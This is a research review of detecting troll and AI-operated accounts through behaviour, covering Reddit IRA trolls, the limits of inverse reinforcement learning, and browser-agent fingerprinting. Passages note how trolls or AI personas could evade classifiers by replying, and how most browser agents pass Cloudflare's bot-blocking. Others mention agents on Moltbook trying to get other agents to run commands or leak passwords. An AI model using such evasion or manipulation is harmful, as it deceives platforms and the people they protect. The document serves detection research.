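The data cover more than 38 million steps of activity by 12,064 Reddit accounts between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of these accounts (the trolls) to Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the other 11,965 are organic. With so few trolls, a classifier could be right 99% of the time by calling every account organic, so in each of 25 runs Schneider and colleagues paired every troll with one organic account by trajectory length and cut the organic trajectories to match. They then split the roughly 198 accounts into three parts and used each part once to test a classifier trained on the other two.

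The classifier received one of four descriptions of each account. Three of these are policies: the empirical policy, which comes from counting, and those from IRL and GAIL. The fourth is a text embedding, for which the language model ModernBERT turned each post into 1,024 numbers that represent its content. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for organic accounts, in percent:

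| Data used | Empirical policy | IRL | GAIL | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 actions | 91.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.2 |
| First 50 actions | 94.4 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 89.7 |
| Full history | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 91.2 |

Behaviour's advantage was largest when there was least data, probably because three short posts contain few words. With full histories, the advantage shrank to between two and four points, or roughly four to seven accounts out of 198.

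The text classifier may also have been unnecessarily weak. Schneider and colleagues used ModernBERT without training it further to recognise trolls, whereas other teams had designed the Twitter detectors around the trolls' language. Reddit also gives a classifier less of a troll's own writing. When somebody shares a link, Reddit by default uses the web page's title as the post's title (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021, *TROLLMAGNIFIER*). Schneider and colleagues used only the title for posts that contained only a link. If a troll mostly shared news stories, most of the classifier's input was therefore headlines written by journalists.

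### Counting works as well as inferring

GAIL's 94.9%, the figure highlighted in the abstract, is one percentage point above the empirical policy, or about two accounts out of 198. IRL scored half a point below the empirical policy.

After three actions, the empirical policy beat both IRL and GAIL by 2.5 points. An account has by then acted in at most three of the twelve states, so most of its empirical policy is empty. IRL and GAIL can fill in the states that the account hasn't yet visited, which should help most when data are scarce, but their estimates for those states apparently added more noise than information.

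IRL and GAIL also had the advantage of tuning, since counting has no comparable settings to adjust. Schneider and colleagues tried 162 combinations of settings for IRL and 36 for GAIL, and chose among them by classification score. With a random forest, IRL scored between 83.3% and 94.2% and GAIL between 90.1% and 95.6%. The median GAIL setting scored about 93.7%, slightly below the empirical policy's 93.9%. GAIL's one-point lead is therefore about what one might expect from trying many settings and keeping a good one.

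The paper's supplement includes an even simpler method, adapted from BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization). It represents an account's history as a string drawn from seven symbols, three for actions (starting a thread, commenting directly on a thread and replying to a comment) and four for time gaps (minutes, hours, days and weeks). An account that starts a thread, starts another three hours later and comments on a thread ten minutes later becomes "thread, hours, thread, minutes, comment". The method then counts single symbols, pairs or triples, and gives less weight to those that most accounts share.

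The supplement gives these scores for the first ten actions:

| Method | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| GAIL | 90.2 |
| BLOC, single symbols | 89.8 |
| BLOC, pairs | 89.8 |
| BLOC, triples | 89.6 |
| IRL | 89.6 |
| Empirical policy | 89.5 |
| Text embedding | 82.2 |
| Digital DNA | 62.4 |

Counts of seven symbols did as well as a policy from a neural-network reward model. Both methods detected about 90% of the trolls and wrongly flagged between 10% and 11% of the organic accounts. Counting pairs or triples did not improve the results, so the order of actions seems to have added little at this length. The BLOC version also leaves out everything other users did, including whether they agreed with the account.

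This doesn't quite prove that action counts alone are enough. BLOC includes time gaps, which the policies leave out, so timing may have made up for the information BLOC lost by ignoring replies. The supplement has no test of the three action counts without the time symbols. Digital DNA uses the same three actions without timing, but it compares accounts by the longest sequence of actions they share, and it caught only 37% of the trolls. With ten actions and three symbols, many unrelated accounts probably share long sequences by chance.

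These ten-action scores don't match the main text, which reports 92.4% or higher for all three policies "by n=10-20" and 87.1% for text. The main text also reports 91.4% for the empirical policy after three actions, so if all the figures came from the same setup, seven more actions would have lowered its score. The two sets of figures probably come from different settings or lengths, so comparing methods within one set is safer. This matters for BLOC because the supplement describes it as weaker than the policies on short histories and nearly level with them at about 20 actions, while the table shows them level at ten.

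The Reddit experiment gives no reason to prefer IRL to counting actions for classifying accounts. This is unsurprising, since the logarithm of an observed policy is always one of the rewards that would explain it. Schneider and colleagues gave the classifier the IRL policies rather than the rewards, so they didn't test whether the rewards would have worked better.

### What gives the trolls away

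The trolls started threads and seldom replied to anyone. Schneider and colleagues grouped the 99 trolls by their GAIL policies and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Accounts | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Starts threads (median 84.6% of actions) |
| 2 | 31 | Comments directly on threads (median 72.5%) |
| 3 | 18 | Closer to organic users, but starts threads more often (34.4% against 4.9%) |

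Accounts in the first two clusters almost never replied to a comment, and those in the third replied less than organic users did. The researchers interpret this as a strategy to broadcast a message rather than converse. A new thread is visible immediately, while a reply deep in a discussion reaches few people.

The choice of comparison group doesn't seem to explain this difference. Saeed and colleagues compared 335 trolls from the same Reddit list with 1,000 random accounts from the 50 subreddits where the trolls were most active. The trolls averaged 42 new threads and 21 comments, and the random accounts averaged 32 threads and 300 comments. Threads therefore made up about two thirds of what the trolls posted and a tenth of what the other accounts posted.

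The result after three actions is harder to interpret, because some of the early success may come from comparing new accounts with old ones. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while organic users more often began by replying. Schneider and colleagues suggest that new users avoid starting threads while they learn a platform's norms. But their data begin in January 2015, so the first three recorded actions of an organic user who joined Reddit in 2012 come from the middle of an established routine. A troll's first three recorded actions are usually the first it ever took, since most accounts on Reddit's list date from between May 2015 and October 2016, according to Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018).

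The trolls were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which is early morning on the American east coast. Schneider and colleagues see this as an attempt to shape the day's discussions before most Americans joined them. But it was 15:00 to 17:00 in St Petersburg, where the Internet Research Agency had its office, so the peak could instead reflect a working day. None of the three policies includes the time of day, so this ambiguity doesn't affect their scores.

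### How ordinary users divide up

Some ordinary users also start threads and rarely talk to anyone. Yuan and colleagues used IRL to infer policies for 662 Reddit users from 15 communities and sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thread Creators | 25 | Start threads and seldom take part in existing ones |
| Root Only | 114 | Comment directly on threads and rarely reply to comments |
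| Root Favored | 263 | Prefer direct comments but sometimes reply |
| Balanced Users | 136 | Mix both, with slightly more replies |
| Disagreers | 124 | Mostly post replies that disagree |

The first group resembles the largest troll cluster, and the second resembles the next largest. A typical Thread Creator posts a question and never returns to the discussion. Only 4% of the users were in this group, but the true share may be higher. Yuan and colleagues assigned users to communities by where they commented most, so the sample could easily miss people who start threads without commenting. About 17% were in the Root Only group. These similarities to the troll clusters may help explain why Schneider and colleagues saw no clear separation between trolls and organic users when they plotted the empirical policies in two dimensions.

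The five groups are a convenient description rather than natural types. Yuan and colleagues chose five as a compromise between one statistical criterion that favoured two groups and another that favoured ten.

Behaviour also differed between communities. Disagreers were common in the subreddits for news and politics but absent among users from those for memes, teenagers, Minecraft and NoFap, a support forum for giving up pornography. The pro-Trump subreddit r/The_Donald had only five among its 45 users. In a sample of its comments, users directed their hostility at outsiders and mostly agreed with one another. However, topic didn't reliably predict behaviour. Football fans and players of the video game League of Legends behaved alike, though they discussed almost entirely different things. Users of two forums about Asian identity behaved differently despite discussing similar things.

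A classifier that compares trolls with organic users from other communities could therefore detect differences between the communities. Schneider and colleagues took their organic users from 15 subreddits about news, political ideology, human rights and sexual identity. The trolls were also active in news and politics, but their most frequent subreddits included r/CryptoCurrency, r/funny and r/Bad_Cop_No_Donut, which is about police misconduct. Starting a thread with a link or a picture may be much more normal in some of these subreddits than in a political discussion.

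The sampling also favoured heavy users, taking up to 250 people for each subreddit and year, including the 50 most active. Matching on trajectory length stops the classifier from using the amount of activity directly, but the first hundred actions of someone who goes on to post thousands of times may not resemble those of a casual user.

### The three accounts that every model missed

Of the three trolls that consistently passed as organic, two started threads in only about 4% and 5% of their actions, and the third in 28.8%. One of the three devoted 77.5% of its actions to replies. Because the posts looked innocent, Schneider and colleagues suggest that Reddit flagged the accounts by mistake or relied on information that outsiders can't see, such as IP addresses. They also suggest that these may have been employees' personal or cover accounts.

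Reddit's list contained mistakes. Global Voices reported that Reddit removed four accounts from the list and unbanned them within a week of publishing it. Three belonged to a digital artist in the Russian city of Omsk who had posted about growing roses and a video game, and who thought using a VPN and switching between accounts might have triggered the ban. The fourth belonged to an American living in Georgia who had warned Twitter about one of the Internet Research Agency's hoaxes in 2014. Schneider and colleagues started from 944 names, the number on the list as first published, so their data may include these four accounts. They anonymised the three missed accounts, so readers can't check whether any of them are among the four.

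If the three accounts were mislabeled, the classifier's true accuracy is slightly higher than reported. If the labels are right, the accounts show that a troll can escape detection just by replying to people. Language models can do this easily, and the personas in the 2025 Claude operation spent much of their effort commenting on other people's posts, so they might look more like the three missed trolls than like the other 96.

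### Noise and simulated takeovers

Schneider and colleagues also replaced some of the recorded actions with random ones. With 10% replaced, the empirical policy scored 93.4%, GAIL 91.4% and IRL 89.9%. With 40% replaced, the scores fell to 90.9%, 88.4% and 87.9%. The empirical policy was again the most robust of the three at most noise levels.

A second test simulated trolls taking over ordinary accounts. When the first 10% of an account's history was organic, the empirical policy scored 90.1% and text scored 88.1%. When half was organic, they were effectively tied at 86.1% and 86.6%, and the empirical policy's results varied more from run to run. The empirical policy lost 4.0 points in this test and text lost 1.5, which doesn't fit the abstract's description of behaviour as degrading more gracefully than text under evasion.

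### One campaign, one list

Ninety-nine trolls from a single organisation are a narrow basis for a general claim about manipulation. All 25 runs used the same trolls and changed only the organic accounts. The ranges that Schneider and colleagues report, such as 92.0% to 97.4% for GAIL, therefore show how much the score varies with the choice of organic users and the split of accounts, but not with the choice of trolls.

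The same people may also have run trolls in both the training and test sets. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), an analysis of the list by researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, notes that many of the most successful accounts shared similar or identical stories. If one employee ran several accounts from the same instructions, some could be in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier would then recognise that employee's habits, which might not help it find trolls from another agency.

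The data are incomplete even within this campaign. Schneider and colleagues could retrieve activity for only 147 of the listed accounts, but Saeed and colleagues had found posts by 335 five years earlier. At least 188 accounts that were once active are therefore missing, and there is no way to know whether they behaved like the 99.

The list contains only accounts that Reddit detected, and the company didn't disclose its methods. According to DFRLab, 662 of the 944 accounts had zero karma (Reddit's score for upvotes and downvotes), and before the 2016 election Reddit had already banned more than half of those with positive karma. If Reddit noticed accounts that posted one thread after another more easily, a classifier trained on the list would learn to find the trolls that Reddit could already find. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may favour tactics that are easy to detect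 automatically.

The list may also have missed many trolls. Saeed and colleagues trained a detector on features such as how often accounts interacted with known trolls or posted under the same titles, and it flagged 1,248 more Reddit accounts. They found some supporting evidence for 66% of these, but much of it was weak. An account could qualify by deleting a single post or using one of ten keywords, which included "people", "money" and "news".

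A detector's high score on a single dataset may reflect how the data was collected. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined widely used datasets of Twitter bots and human accounts. On one of the most popular, a single yes-or-no question separated the two with 98% accuracy. Detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others because they had learned patterns created by the way researchers gathered and labelled the accounts. Hays and colleagues recommend running simple models alongside complex ones and testing across datasets. On Reddit, the simple model did as well as the complex ones. This could mean that trolls are easy to recognise in general, or only in this sample, and only a test on another campaign could show which.

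Saeed and colleagues also tested a second campaign, 28 accounts that promoted the interests of the United Arab Emirates, and reported 99.3% accuracy. They first retrained their detector on those accounts, so the result doesn't show whether it could detect an operation it wasn't trained on. Ezzeddine and colleagues seem to have retrained theirs in the same way in their 2023 study, using accounts from the 2020 US election.

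A third operation on Reddit would have been almost invisible to these methods. In December 2019, Reddit named 61 accounts from a Russian campaign that spread forged documents and false stories. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*, describes one that posted its only comment 70 seconds after it was created. Thirteen others seem to have existed only to upvote posts. A single comment falls well short of the ten interactions that Schneider and colleagues require, and their encoding has no action for a vote. But hiding this way probably reduced the campaign's reach. Almost none of its stories gained an audience, and Nimmo thinks the disposable accounts may be part of the reason. This is some of the best evidence so far that operators lose reach when they disguise their behaviour, although some of the forgeries were also clumsy enough to put readers off on their own.

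Twitter's archives contain enough campaigns for a better test. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains a detector on 12 campaigns and tests it on eight others, including some by actors absent from the training data. It also matches ordinary accounts to the campaigns by topic as well as by amount of activity. The same matching would have removed much of the doubt about the Reddit comparison group.

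## Whether an inferred reward reveals an objective

Working out what an account is trying to achieve is harder than classifying the account. Even with an endless log and exact knowledge of the account's policy and other users' responses, an analyst would have to choose among infinitely many rewards that fit its behavior.

### Three motives for the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy if the actor follows the maximum-entropy model. They all have the form

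$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where $V$ can assign any number to each state. Every choice of $V$ gives a reward that reproduces the policy exactly, and no other rewards do. The formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equations. A policy reveals how much more the actor values one action than another, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself and how much from the states it leads to.

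This leaves one unknown number per state. The Twitter scheme of Luceri and colleagues has twelve state-action pairs across three states. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so even a perfectly known policy gives only nine independent numbers and leaves three unknown. On Reddit, a policy gives 60 of the 72 numbers. A longer log makes the known numbers more accurate but doesn't provide the missing ones.

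The invented account posts 80% of the time in both of its states, N (no feedback) and F (feedback). Suppose that the discount factor is still 0.9 and posting still leads to F half the time and otherwise to N, but waiting now always leads to N. Each of these three rewards then produces the account's behaviour:

| Reward | Post in N | Wait in N | Post in F | Wait in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes posting, indifferent to feedback | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
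| Seeks feedback, indifferent to posting | −1.609 | −1.609 | 1.471 | 1.471 |
| Likes posting, dislikes feedback | 1.163 | −1.609 | −1.918 | −4.690 |

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so only the differences between rewards matter. Under the first reward, posting is worth 1.386 more than waiting in either state. Under the second, posting itself is worth nothing, but being in F is worth 3.081 more than being in N. Posting raises the probability of reaching F by 0.5, so its advantage is 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.081, which is again 1.386. Under the third, posting itself is worth twice as much as under the first, but the lower reward for getting attention cancels half of that.

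The motive an analyst reports depends on the form of reward they allow. If only actions can earn rewards, the analyst will conclude that the account likes posting. If only states can, as in the method Schneider and colleagues used on Reddit, the analyst will conclude that the account seeks feedback. If both can, many pairs of action and state weights fit the account's behavior, and the pair the algorithm returns depends on its starting point.

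If $V$ is set to zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly do something similar, which amounts to assuming that the actor cares only about immediate rewards.

A reward of restricted form can at least fail to fit the behavior. If the invented account posted 80% of the time in N but 60% in F, no reward based only on states could explain it, because posting has the same effect on the next state in both cases. Cao and colleagues give the general condition as a system with many more equations than unknowns, so most policies have no exact state-only reward. For those policies, an analyst who insists on a state-only reward will get an approximation.

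Luceri and colleagues conclude that Russian trolls tweet regardless of feedback, and this ambiguity undermines that kind of conclusion. The effect of an action on later feedback can differ between their three states, so the data may narrow the choice of reward more than in the two-state example. Any such narrowing, however, depends on the sparse transition estimates.

### What would tell the motives apart

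Suppose the platform hid the account's posts from everyone else, so that posting no longer brought feedback. An account that only likes posting would still post 80% of the time. One that seeks feedback would drop to 50%, since neither action would bring it any reward. One that dislikes feedback would rise to 94%.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the same reward produced both and the environments or discount factors differ enough. In the two-state example, either hiding the posts or changing the discount factor by any amount is enough. The proof assumes the analyst knows both policies exactly. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

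Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that an observer free to design any environment needs only a small number of experiments to infer the rewards of an actor that always behaves optimally. Some harmless ambiguity remains. For example, the observer can't tell whether the rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but both sets create the same incentives because they differ only in scale and zero point.

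*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing among a fixed set of environments. The method tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally useful reward.

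These methods suit a robotics laboratory, where an expert demonstrates the same task under different conditions. Outside researchers with an old log can't change the conditions. A platform could delay or hide replies to a suspicious account and see whether it posts less, but an operator who noticed might change the account's instructions, and its policies before and after the intervention would then no longer share a reward. Comparing two accounts doesn't solve the problem unless the analyst already knows that they have the same objective.

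### When the actor doesn't follow the model

So far, we have assumed that the actor follows the maximum-entropy model perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when it doesn't. Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an actor's reward produces its actions. Most methods assume some form of noisy optimality, with a fixed discount factor and risk neutrality. But people often discount the future differently and avoid or seek risk.

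Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate behaviour and using it to understand an actor's motives. A false reward is tolerable in the first case as long as the imitation works, but the second requires the correct reward. Detecting trolls with a classifier is closer to the first use, while saying what the trolls want is the second.

Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't avoid the problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an actor's reward and behavioural model generally can't be inferred together. For example, an account that posts 80% of the time might like posting and usually choose well, or dislike posting and usually choose badly, and its log would be the same either way. The paper also cites Skalse and Abate's finding that assuming the wrong behavioural model almost always gives the wrong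 reward. IRL still returns a well-defined reward in this situation, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, so the output may give no sign of the error.

The size of the error in the inferred reward depends on the analyst's mistake. If the invented account seeks feedback and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the inferred value of feedback falls only from 3.08 to 2.92. But if the true discount factor is 0.5, the correct value is 5.55.

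Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct behavioural model can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, this can happen even if the actor is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state. However, the proof uses an artificial actor that departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data. This construction needs a continuum of actions, and the platform schemes have only four or six actions.

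Their second result is more encouraging. It requires that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downward by at least some amount $c$ as the reward weights change. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected error in the inferred weights then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

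Here $\theta^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde{\theta}$ are the inferred ones, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the actor's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that the analyst's model predicts for the true weights. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward in tests with simulated biases, in grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, and with a bias derived from real players.

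The guarantee is much weaker for very regular accounts. With two actions and a discount factor of 0, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of posting. The curvature is 0.16 for an account that posts 80% of the time and about 0.01 for one that posts 99% of the time, as software easily can. If the right reward would make the model predict 74% posts but the account posts 80% of the time, the inferred reward gap is too large by 0.34. If the model would predict 97% and the account posts 99% of the time, the gap is too large by 1.12.

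In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage to reward inference than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An analyst who assumes the person can see both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much larger. An employee at a troll farm who thinks only about today's quota could mislead an analyst in the same way.

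*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies wrong assumptions about which options the actor had. Some are "provably neutral", meaning they make no difference on average, while the worst lead to inferring the opposite of the true reward. This matters for AI-operated accounts because the harness determines what the model can do. If the harness has no function for replying, an analyst may infer from the lack of replies that the account dislikes conversation.

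Misjudging how random the actor is can also be harmless. If the analyst assumes too little randomness, all the rewards compatible with the policy shrink by the same factor and keep their order. The error matters when comparing accounts, because a careless account with strong preferences can look the same as a careful one with weak preferences.

### Testing whether any utility fits

Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward for any policy in which every action has a nonzero probability, even the policy of an account that chooses its actions at random. Finding a reward that fits an account's actions is therefore no evidence that the account has an objective.

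The economic theory of revealed preference infers what people want from what they buy, and it includes a test that behaviour can fail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the theory as a form of IRL. The data are a series of choices, each with the prices and budget at the time. Afriat's theorem states that some utility function that always increases with consumption explains the choices if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

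GARP forbids certain circles of preference. Suppose an account has ten minutes a day for posts and replies. On Monday a post takes two minutes and a reply takes one, and on Tuesday it's the other way round:

| | Choice | Time used | Time the other day's choice would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 posts, 2 replies | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Tuesday | 2 posts, 4 replies | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

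On Monday, the account could have made Tuesday's choice with two minutes to spare, so it must prefer Monday's choice. The same reasoning applied to Tuesday implies that it must prefer Tuesday's choice. No utility function that values both posts and replies can explain both choices.

Real choices contain mistakes, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. One common measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. In this example it is 0.8. The index is easy to compute, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if some of the compared options cost exactly the same.

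A platform log is poorly suited to this test. It contains no prices, and if prices and the budget never changed, no series of choices that used the whole budget could violate GARP. Krishnamurthy considers an observer who varies the conditions, such as a drone that manoeuvres to see how an enemy radar responds. A platform could perhaps do this by changing how many posts and replies it allows per hour. Even then, passing the test would only show that some utility function fits the choices. The method returns a set of such functions, and any order-preserving transformation of one fits equally well. Krishnamurthy also discusses how a radar could hide its utility from such an observer, and an operator could try the same.

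Researchers have given tests of this kind to language models, typically by asking a model to divide a budget among goods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. *Revealed Rationality* suggests keeping the model's role or persona the same within each set of choices. Otherwise, a model that is consistent in each of two roles could fail because the test mixes them. An account whose operator rewrites its instructions during a campaign could fail for the same reason.

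### Language models and the Markov assumption

IRL assumes that an account's next action depends only on its recorded state. A language model's actions depend on everything in its prompt, which may include a persona, operator instructions, notes from earlier sessions and the conversation so far. The platform's log contains almost none of this.

Suppose an AI-operated account has instructions to post heavily for a week and then post less. It posts 95% of the time in the first week and 65% in the second, with the same number of decisions in each. An analyst who doesn't know about the instructions sees an overall posting rate of 80%. With a discount factor of 0, the inferred reward gap is 1.39, but the right figures are 2.94 for the first week and 0.62 for the second.

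Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid-world experiment in which the model saw the whole grid at each step but not its earlier moves, so its choice could depend only on the current state. An agent running a social media account would be much less useful to its operator without memory.

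*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions under which behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal. The observer must see the full situation and be able to design new environments for the agent. The agent must always choose the best action for its goal and carry the goal over perfectly to new environments. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

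Their own experiments illustrate one reason. They told a language model to reach a goal square in a series of mazes, some of which contained a key. When the key opened a door on the route, the model collected it every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. IRL might well assign the key a positive reward, though nobody had asked the model to collect it.

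### Aim, instructions and habits

An AI-operated account's actions can reflect the operator's aim, the operator's instructions, or the model's habits. Suppose an account answers every reply it gets. The operator may want to win people over one at a time, the operator may have told the model to answer everyone for the first month so that the account looks genuine, or the model may tend to answer whenever it can. Inverse reinforcement learning could infer the same reward in all three cases.

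Instructions matter a great deal on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that define each agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and patterns of engagement. It calls this "delegated agency" because software carries out a person's instructions while interacting with other agents and the platform. The underlying model's characteristics may also affect what an agent does.

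An analyst who recovered such a file would know the instructions but might still not know the aim. "Be friendly and talk about football" could describe a hobbyist's bot or the warm-up period of a political campaign. An agent may also follow instructions from someone other than its operator, and so serve that person's purpose. 10a Labs classified 3,378 Moltbook posts as malicious, including some that tried to get other agents to run commands or hand over passwords.

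Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found that both instructions and habits affected the values they inferred from models' choices. They had models choose among eight remarks in situations such as commenting on a friend's bad cake. From the choices, they inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than similar instructions shifted people's.

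In a separate experiment, Murthy and colleagues trained two open models with different sets of feedback and different training methods. The starting model and the data used to build it seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the method did. Tendencies from early training can therefore persist after a developer tries to change a model's priorities.

Murthy and colleagues could separate these influences because they controlled both the prompts and the models. A platform usually sees one model following one unknown set of instructions. A troll classifier trained on AI-operated trolls and human organic users may therefore learn patterns specific to the model that ran the trolls. It could then flag a harmless account that uses the same model and miss a troll that uses a different one.

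### Models whose goals the researchers knew

The best check on IRL is to apply it to an actor whose objective the researcher already knows. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with two small language models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They used a known reward to train the models to write less toxic text, then tried to recover that reward from the models' output.

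The method looks for a reward that scores non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model by a clear margin. The inferred rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original training went badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than chance.

The inferred rewards were also good enough to train new models. The share of toxic output from the smaller model fell from 5.6% to 4.2% with the original reward and to 4.1% with the inferred one. Skalse and Abate point out that the reward doesn't have to be the true one for this use of IRL.

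The result is less impressive as evidence that the method can discover an unknown objective. Joselowitz and colleagues worked from text, which contains the toxicity directly, whereas a platform's log of actions has nothing comparable. They also gave the method toxic and non-toxic examples to separate, so it didn't have to discover that the training goal concerned toxicity. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar account wouldn't know which contrast to look for.

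The ambiguity appeared here too. Eight of the rewards inferred for the smaller model performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that best suits the task. An investigator trying to establish what an operator wants can't choose on that basis.

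The grid-world experiment by Okcu and colleagues is closer to working from a platform log, because they inferred rewards from actions. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a fixed maze. The researchers fitted a simple form of maximum-entropy IRL, which compares moves by the value of the square each one leads to. They used 3,194 decisions, far more than most accounts provide, and described the states with data from inside the model, which a platform wouldn't have.

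The fitted reward predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in held-out data, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. When the researchers made the model choose without reasoning first, the figure was only 29.2%. The same method worked considerably better on a planning program that always took a best route, so the model's inconsistency was probably part of the difficulty. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. IRL has to treat such a move as either a preference or random noise, although it seems to have been a bad choice made despite correct information.

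## Identifying AI agents from their clicks, typing and timing

Websites can often recognise a language-model agent from the way it types, scrolls and clicks. The studies that show this use ordinary classifiers rather than IRL, and the classifiers identify the agent's software but not its objective.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with a script that recorded key presses, scrolling and mouse movements. Visitors booked a flight, shopped, or read a forum thread and wrote a long reply. The researchers ran each of seven agents 1,000 times across these tasks. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. For comparison, 56 students supplied 546 recordings from their own computers.

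The mouse gave the clearest sign of an agent. People move the pointer across the screen in a continuous path, but the agents' pointers jumped to the target at the moment of the click. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Their typing differed from one agent to another:

| Agent | How it enters text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes it with Ctrl+V |
| Atlas, Comet | Trigger a paste directly |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the whole field in one step |
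| Manus | Presses keys 1.4 milliseconds apart, holding each for 53 |
| Browser Use | Presses keys 5.3 milliseconds apart, holding each for 10 |
| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters, then presses keys 9.5 milliseconds apart |

People left much longer and more variable gaps between keys, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

Many of these quirks come from the harness rather than the language model. Skyvern's code makes it switch input methods when 20 characters remain, and Browser Use's code makes it clear each field before filling it. A programmer could quickly remove either behavior. Instructions to the model may be less effective at removing quirks. The prompt for the forum task told the agents to type instead of pasting, but only Claude changed its method, and its key presses then came less than a millisecond apart, faster than any person can type.

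The researchers' classifier, FP-Agent, used 50 features of this kind and told the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. A classifier that used only browser settings, such as screen size and fonts, scored 0.82, because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

The classifier was worse at identifying agents from behaviour alone when the task was unfamiliar. After training on two of the tasks, it scored 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flights. Adding the browser's settings raised all three scores above 0.93, but the local agents ran on the same few computers, so the classifier may have partly recognised the computers. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers these scores, so they don't show how often the classifier took an agent for a person.

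Wang and colleagues then switched on the free bot-blocking tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, while FP-Agent detected all seven agents. FP-Agent had an advantage because it had trained on hundreds of labelled visits by the same agents to the same site. Still, most of these agents could get past a common defence without trying to hide.

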